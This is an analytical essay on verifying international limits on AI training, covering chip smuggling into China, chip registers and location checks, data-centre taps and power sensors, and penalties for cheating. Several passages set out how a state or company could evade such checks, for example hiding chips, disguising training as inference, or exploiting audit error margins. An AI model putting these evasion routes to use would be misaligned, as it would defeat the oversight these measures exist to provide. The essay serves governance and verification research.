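Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

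Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes. The scaling is mostly guesswork. Its central assumption is that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

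The other method starts from dealers inside China. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 of them, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds a share for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 chips. The two figures are close, but both rely on some of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

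Export controls are in some ways harder to enforce than a treaty would be. Reselling a banned chip is legal inside China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chinese government also reportedly helps the smugglers. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security set up a working group under the ministry's chief to help companies acquire chips and bring them into China.

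If China joined an agreement like MIRI's, it would have to prosecute the dealers and let inspectors in. That would probably put many private smugglers out of business. It would do much less to stop a government that signed the agreement intending to cheat, because that government could still use its spy agency.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip smuggling. In one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025, though other passages in the indictment suggest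 at least half of the chips went there.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown where they are, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that none reached China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, traced a network of owners who may have ties to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

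The authorities were slow to act. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives a timeline from the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and local officials inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

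Members of Congress have since asked why it took so long. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. They requested documents and answers by 1 December. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. In a separate letter, senators urged Commerce to close gaps that allow smuggling and remote access.

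Both cases suggest that very large schemes tend to come to light, but only after a great many chips have moved. One broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also work back through earlier deals. Small deals leave much less evidence. Epoch AI lists a merchant with 60 chips and a student with six, but it knows about them only because reporters went looking for them.

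### Renting chips abroad

None of these estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until recently. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 meant to close that loophole. Data centres abroad need a licence if they could supply substantial computing to companies based in China or other countries on an American restricted list. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), they also have to check who owns or controls their customers. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need licences too, because of the risk that buyers there will send the chips on.

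The rule caps such use at 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or a group of linked ones, unless BIS approves more. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the cap equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, these could complete a run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. The cap is meant to keep China away from the frontier, and it is much too loose to enforce a limit like MIRI's.

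### Finding old chips and following new ones

When Nvidia compared Megaspeed's imports with what it found at the company's sites, it was doing on a small scale what a worldwide chip register would have to do:

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

New chips are fairly easy to count because the supply chain is so concentrated. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each side would send inspectors to check. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes this as the easy step. New chips would go straight to data centres that the other country could audit.

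Finding the chips already in use would take more work. Most are in data centres large enough to detect from satellite images and power use. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. These records often don't lead to the chip's user, because a chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, notes that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling.

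Investigators have other ways to trace chips after losing track of them. BIS already uses trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers. American officials have hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Kondi used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had gone to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Finished models can also provide clues. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

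A register would still contain errors. A 3 per cent error in the number of chips made would equal the total number smuggled into China. Inspectors would also need to see scrapped chips for themselves, since an owner could report working ones as broken.

### Checking a chip's location

A register would be more reliable if chips could report where they were. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

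greatest possible distance = 300,000 km/s × delay / 2

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another computer cannot answer for it.

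*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is harder to fool than satellite positioning. The method is much less precise, but good enough to help enforce export controls. The institute also thinks developers could add it soon and fairly cheaply, using only software.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar view after comparing five kinds of check. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only signal timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results.

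Critics point out that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. The first objection is right, but it matters less for a training limit, under which inspectors would check what happens at known sites anyway. Tracking would help them by flagging chips that respond from the wrong place or stop responding. A chip may stop responding only because it has failed or its network is down, but if a thousand chips registered to one owner stopped together, inspectors would know to visit that owner.

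The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on advanced chips that leave the United States. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

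The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

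The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, which might be signal timing or only "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

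Even a strict version of the chip register would leave a big gap if governments used it to enforce a training limit. It covers exports and transfers abroad, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. China would be unlikely to accept a register that left those chips out.

### How much a state could hide

Under Plan A, inspectors would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten applies this figure to the world's chips in one passage and to China's in another. The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 1.5 per cent of those were missing, a covert project could have 3 million. If China held a tenth of the total, roughly its share of recent sales, 1.5 per cent of its chips would be 300,000.

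The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total. This figure is based on an estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. That is an 80 per cent range, and it assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently. Smugglers have already brought about 3 per cent of the world's stock into China, so enforcement would have to get much better.

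Smuggling chips is also easier than running them in secret for years. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in late 2025, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw more than half a gigawatt, as much as 400,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less power, and a secret project could spread them over many sites, but it would then need more staff, who might talk. According to Plan A, someone would very likely detect a project of this size eventually, though this is less certain without new tools such as reliable lie detectors, which the scenario assumes will exist by 2040.

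They expect a covert project to be slow because it has so little computing. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives their best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower. The 80 per cent range is 3.5 to 8. In the scenario about half of the world's chips do AI research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If the same rule holds for larger cuts, the project would be slower than all that research combined by a factor of

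6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 60

The project would need ten years to make the progress that everyone else made in two months. It would be only about ten times slower than a single company with a tenth of the world's research chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the plan's calculation, even a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

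Better methods could shorten that time considerably. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public, which would let a covert project copy every discovery. Partly for that reason, the plan would have companies make progress mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. Starting from a stolen frontier model would also save a covert project years of work. Larsen lists weight theft and distillation among the open questions, and says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate of a decade therefore depends as much on good security at the declared data centres as on an accurate count of chips.

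### What a small group could hold

A small group faces a much tighter constraint. In three smuggling deals on Epoch AI's list, buyers in China paid about $50,000 a chip. At that price, $3 million buys 60 H100s and leaves nothing for electricity or staff. Legal buyers pay less, and some others apparently do too. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

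The table compares these amounts with what a forbidden run would need. The last column assumes 40 per cent efficiency.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small group with $3 million, at smugglers' prices | 60 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Needed to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling | 325 | 10²⁴ |
| Needed to match Grok 4 | 170,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Needed to reach Aguirre's proposed cap | 325,000 | 10²⁷ |
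| Covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.5 per cent of the world's chips in 2029 | 3 million | 9 × 10²⁷ |

The covert project has more than 8,000 times as many chips as the small group. It could exceed even Aguirre's cap in a single season, while the small group would need about 16 months to reach MIRI's much lower ceiling. A register that missed 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could miss 50,000 groups of that size. Their chips would be dangerous mainly if one organisation could gather them and train a single model.

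Governments deciding how accurate a chip register must be should therefore think mostly about states and very large companies. The number of chips that would have to go unrecorded to hide a serious state project is thousands of times larger than the number a criminal group could buy. Tracking every chip would be very expensive and would do little to stop dangerous training as long as that training needs thousands of chips.

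Running a large model takes far fewer chips than training one. A group with 60 H100s could run seven copies of Llama 3.1 405B, and no realistic register would reliably detect those chips. A state could run tens of thousands of copies on its hidden chips.

### Why chips will get harder to count

Counting chips depends on having few factories to watch, and there may be more in future, especially in China. In December 2025 the American government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, partly in the hope that Chinese companies would keep using American designs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but do not seem to have changed China's drive to make its own chips. Inspectors could count Chinese-made chips only with China's cooperation. An agreement between only the United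 States and its allies would miss them, and the number missed would grow every year.

The total stock of chips is also growing. Plan A assumes it will rise from 20 million to 200 million H100-equivalents. If 3 per cent always went unregistered, the missing stock would grow from 600,000 to 6 million H100-equivalents. New chips are easier to register than old ones, so the missing share should fall if registration begins early. Each year of delay adds millions of chips that inspectors would have to trace later.

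Old chips also get cheap. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, now costs a few hundred dollars second-hand, judging by the prices Puri found. If H100s fell that far, $3 million would buy several thousand of them, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in a week or two. That many would draw several megawatts, which is hard to hide. H100s have also held their value well so far, and a limit on making new chips would probably keep old ones expensive for longer. Still, a register that stopped tracking chips after their first owners had finished with them would miss the ones small groups could most easily afford.

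Better hardware and methods could eventually make the chip count useless. Astral Codex Ten warns that once an ordinary university's computers can train a dangerous AI, rival states could no longer make a deal without trusting each other, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Governments could slow this progress somewhat with modest measures, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic growth. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two, while a dangerous training run still needs more chips than people can easily hide.

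## Checking how declared chips are used, and responding to violations

A register records where a chip is but not what it is computing. The same chips in a declared data centre could be used to answer customers' questions, run permitted experiments or train a forbidden model. The owner knows which but may have a reason to lie, and even an honest owner has trade secrets and customers' data to protect. Inspectors therefore have to check the owner's account without reading everything that passes through the chips.

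Auditors also have to check that the account is complete. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule on AI development depends on both checks, including rules that seem unrelated to compute. For example, if a rule only required safety measures, a company could leave them switched off on chips the auditors didn't know about.

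### Re-running a random sample

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes in detail how rival states could check each other's data centres. On a cluster that serves customers, it would work roughly like this:

1. Inspectors fit taps to the cables that connect a group of a few hundred chips to everything else. A tap copies the traffic by splitting the light in the fibre.
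2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes completely if any of the data changes. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
3. The owner keeps the data and a log of what the chips were doing at the time.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the data centre.
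5. That system checks the data against the hashes and runs the calculations again. If the log says that a certain model answered a certain question, the same model should now give the same answer.
6. Each side has its own computer in the system, and a verdict comes out only if the two agree.

The inspectors already hold the hashes when they choose what to check, so the owner can't rewrite the records to fit the check. An owner who can't produce data that match a hash fails the check. If the data match but repeating the calculation gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work or the equipment may have failed, and someone has to investigate.

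The samples can be tiny. Suppose that each record covers a 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, involves as much computing as 125 million such answers. If the owner logged the run as ordinary answers and inspectors re-ran a fraction p of all records, they would have a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^125,000,000

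of picking at least one false record. This is above 95 per cent even if they check only one record in 40 million. But the sum assumes that the hidden work left records. Sampling cannot catch work that never crossed a tap.

Checking a calculation by re-running it also requires the results to match, but AI chips may round numbers slightly differently each time. In the discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, one side says that prototypes have an error of about 1 per cent, so an undeclared model could produce 1 per cent of a server's output without arousing suspicion. The other side replies that the error applies to single tokens, and that an answer written by the wrong model would stand out because far more than 1 per cent of its tokens would differ.

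Cryptography may eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that means a proof takes up to 95 times as much computing as the answer itself, a data centre that spent 1 per cent of its computing on proofs could cover about one answer in 9,500, a much larger share than the example above requires. But each proof covers only one answer and can't show that the chips did nothing else.

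Slowing the links between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, would make it harder to use the chips for anything other than their declared purpose. Plan A would remove the fast network that joins racks and limit the speed of the remaining one. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds. The compression used for Covenant-72B would cut the time to about 45 minutes, so this limit would greatly slow forbidden training but might not stop it.

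*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers several quick measures of this kind, including re-running computations precisely enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output unexplained. It concludes that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. This is a guess, and the time needed could be much shorter if AI did the research.

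Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, and taps on its internal links 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For Anthropic's $35 billion site at New Carlisle, the external taps would cost less than $3.5 million and the internal ones between $70 million and $525 million. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the cheaper arrangement, with taps on every wire that carries information in or out.

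### Six layers of verification

Taps are one of six ways to check compliance that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They call the methods layers because each could detect violations without the others if governments built it fully, so a cheater would have to get past all six. The table lists the weakness they describe in each layer and how ready the layer is, updated with work from 2026.

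| Layer | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what a chip runs | Basic versions are common; secure metering needs years of research | A state may not trust chips that its rival designed or supplied |
| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared work | Designs and many of the parts exist | Fast internal links are hard to tap |
| Sensors | Compare power use with the declared work | Good results in early tests | Inspectors need to know what honest work looks like |
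| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Could start now | A project may have few staff, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Features built into chips could eventually give the most precise information, but they will take the longest to put in place. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each counting down an allowance of permitted computing. With up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together use at most half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The hard part is making them secure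 and getting them into use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread, so a project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The system overview recommends giving up on building complex chips that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In the overview's design, the two sides therefore share only parts that are easy to inspect, such as the glass that splits light. For anything more complicated, each side brings its own computer and the two sides compare results.

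Sensors have made the most visible progress since Baker and colleagues wrote. Ansari reported in April 2026 that software could recognise training with 95 per cent accuracy when the owner cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against owners who disguised their work. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) described such a test, which used a power meter outside the chips to detect the regular rhythm of training hidden among declared inference. The method worked against many kinds of disguise and detected most of the hidden runs within a day. Parshall had looked for the same rhythm in the electricity supply of whole buildings, much farther from the chips.

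The method works for training in which all the chips run in sync, so good results there don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's current draw with a recording of the declared work. It too can detect hidden training, but the check fails without warning if the recording is corrupt.

The three layers that depend on people are available now, but they aren't fully independent of one another, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes relying on inspectors instead of new devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and records of every computing job, question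 employees, and look at the hardware. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use.

The companies would give up most of their secrets to inspectors. Choussat and Khoja respond that a determined state would obtain those secrets anyway, because employees change jobs, publish research and take bribes, and hackers get in. This is a fair point about China and the United States, but it is less reassuring about everyone else, because each inspector is one more person who could pass on frontier methods, and small groups gain from any method that becomes public.

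Governments that would accept neither this much access nor unproven devices could still switch data centres off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says a treaty to pause training would probably mean this today. Inspectors and satellites would watch the idle sites, which could reopen once verification improved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues for investing early in verification, because the available tools will affect which agreements are politically possible.

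### When training looks like inference

Many of these designs aim to show only that a data centre is doing inference. But much of the computing in reinforcement learning is itself inference, so a data centre that did nothing else could still be doing most of the computing for a training run. Inspectors couldn't tell this from the calculations alone, because a model does the same arithmetic whether it is solving a programming problem for a customer or in training. They would also have to find out where the answers went. Even answers to ordinary customers can become part of training, because companies train new models on some of them.

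Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips do only inference. That approach suits a complete pause on training, and Plan A would begin with it. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder but would allow some training to continue. MIRI's draft needs this harder check because it permits approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The check is also likely to be more expensive, since inspectors would have to tap the fast internal links or treat the whole cluster as one unit.

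Dean and Larsen propose limiting how companies divide their computing, and would use a log of computing jobs to check compliance. The log would record who started each job, which chips and data it used, and whether the output of any inference was used in training. People and AI systems would sort the jobs, counting any work that made models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classified them correctly.

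Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research could actually be using 21 per cent. In the post announcing the plan, they estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An error of six percentage points would shorten that delay.

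The same error would make a low limit on individual runs unenforceable. Six per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about 100,000, which could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, or 300 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Auditing percentages can support a limit set as a percentage, but inspectors would have to check individual jobs to enforce a ceiling on each run.

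### Punishing a company

A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated, because software has bugs and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. Inspectors can't excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, since that would make cheating safe, or treat every one as a violation, since false alarms would soon wreck the agreement. The system overview therefore proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps in which the chips' owner discloses more and more until the cause is clear.

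Governments can fine a company that cheats, but the fines in existing laws are small compared with what a frontier model might earn. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, about the cost of one or two very large training runs. A company that expected a forbidden model to put it far ahead of its competitors might decide to break the rules and pay the fine.

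Losing the right to operate is a much stronger threat. A government can withdraw a licence, cut off chips or cloud services, shut a data centre and prosecute the people in charge. The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that it could force a company to withdraw its best models even without a licensing law. It is less certain that a government would do this to its own leading company while a foreign rival kept going, or while its armed forces depended on the company's models.

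Chips that stopped working without a renewed licence would make enforcement faster. They would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to disable chips.

### Deterring a state

Export bans are the most credible penalty against a state, because the United States already uses them and only a few firms can make advanced chips. But smugglers got an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, so a ban is more likely to slow a large project than to stop it. A ban also no longer works as a threat once it is in place, so the United States would have to allow chip sales to China before the risk of losing them could deter cheating.

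The penalty is also one-sided. American companies design most of the chips and American allies make them, so China could not do the same to the United States. It could restrict exports of rare earth metals, as it has in trade disputes, but that would not quickly stop data centres already running. General economic sanctions have similar problems, since the two countries trade so much that either would hurt itself by sanctioning the other, and few other countries could afford to sanction either.

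Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider harsher measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects before letting it gain lasting dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. The threat of such attacks should deter each side from trying to race ahead. Choussat and Khoja also count on export controls and sabotage to slow a state that refused inspections.

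The threat of attack can deter a dangerous project only if the attacker knows the project exists, can judge how close it is to success and can act in time. Large data centres are visible and vulnerable, but a covert project spread over many sites would be hard to find, and copies of its weights would survive the loss of a building. Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on a weapons programme, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

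Bombing a data centre in the United States or China could also start a war between nuclear powers. A government might take that risk if it believed a rival was about to gain permanent control over it, but is unlikely to do so because someone trained a model slightly above a treaty's ceiling. Threats of force are therefore most believable against the largest violations, and smaller ones need penalties that governments would actually impose. All of these threats depend on good evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

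### What nuclear inspections can teach

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is good evidence that bitter rivals can let inspectors into secret places when both want an agreement to survive. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath covers that hid the design. Hashes would similarly let inspectors check a data centre without reading its data.

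Counting chips is not enough, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. A small verification error could also matter more than it did in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so either would have gained little by hiding a few more. But a single hidden AI project might matter a great deal if it produced a model that could rapidly improve itself.

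Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear bomb programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA later sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Under an AI agreement, even perfect checks of declared data centres would leave the same gap unless inspectors could also search elsewhere. Inspections also last only as long as both governments want them. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

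The IAEA expects its seals to show when someone has broken them, not to be unbreakable, and Ansari suggests that hardware for checking AI could aim for the same standard. A state that wants to cheat in secret would then have to avoid leaving any trace, every time, which is harder than breaking a device once.

### Reaching small groups through national law

Very little of this applies to a small group. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. The small group's 500 rented chips would fall below that scale. If even 1 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 16, inspectors would have to fit taps and secure computers at 12,500 places to cover them.

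Sanctions and sabotage are meant for states, so a treaty would have to reach small groups through its members' own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by requiring each member to ban people in its territory from doing what the treaty prohibits. Governments could do the same with a training limit, leaving ordinary police and courts to deal with offenders. International inspectors would then need to check only that each government had passed the law and was enforcing it.

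Cloud companies and chip sellers would do much of the practical work of enforcement. A cloud company can immediately stop a run on chips it rents out, and a large illegal purchase requires a seller willing to break the law. A customer might divide a run into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this, though customers who use several companies would remain harder to catch.

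Controlling the supply of chips matters most against people whom punishment does not deter. A company with $3 million has money to lose and an owner who can be prosecuted, but a terrorist planning an attack may not care about a fine or even prison. Member countries also could not enforce their laws against a group in a country that had not joined the agreement, so the group's only obstacle would be foreign suppliers' refusal to sell or rent it chips.

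## The costs of limits for freedom, power and defence

Enforcing a training limit would affect many people who never meant to break it, because chip sellers have to identify all their customers in order to refuse a terrorist group. Critics also fear that a limit would give a few governments and companies too much power, keep better tools from defenders, and lead to a burst of progress when it ended.

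### How much surveillance a limit would need

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Critics reply that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and reactors without knowing what people do with the electricity. But people use AI chips for medicine, business and private conversation, and the same chips can train a forbidden model. Critics therefore argue that governments can't find the forbidden uses without looking at the permitted ones. One adviser on American chip export controls spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous uses and concluded that there was probably none. The adviser still supports some export controls and customer checks, but fears that much stricter controls could help a government make its own power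 permanent.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, compares chip regulation to the American government's existing controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard against theft, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that any doctor in the state can consult. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the system hasn't turned the country into a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and their owners are bigger. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America, when it is now about average.

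The comparison is convincing for factories and data centres but less so for the people who use the chips. The medicines database records what each patient buys, and what people type into an AI model can reveal far more about them than a prescription. How much a government would learn about them depends on how inspectors check that a data centre isn't being used for training.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make it technically easy for a government to read people's questions to AI models and the answers, because inspectors would tap the data centres that run almost all of the models. The plan promises some users "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of what they ask. But it would fully guarantee this on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and offer a weaker version on up to 100 million, while up to 100 billion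 would have no such protection. If the world ever had that many chips, 99.9 per cent of them would be unprotected. A government could also drop the privacy terms later while keeping the taps in place.

Inspectors who received only hashes of the traffic couldn't read it. That would protect users from foreign inspectors but not necessarily from their own government, which could order the data centre's owner to hand over the original traffic. Owners would have to store that traffic until inspectors had chosen a sample to re-run, so this kind of check is hard to combine with zero data retention.

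One of the plan's writers replied to the critic that surveillance would probably be worse if the race continued, and that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing. Alexander adds that people have already lost much of this privacy. Banks know whom their customers pay. OpenAI staff once debated whether to tell the police about a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. The company decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. These examples show that Plan A would not start AI surveillance, but they are a weak argument for adding to it.

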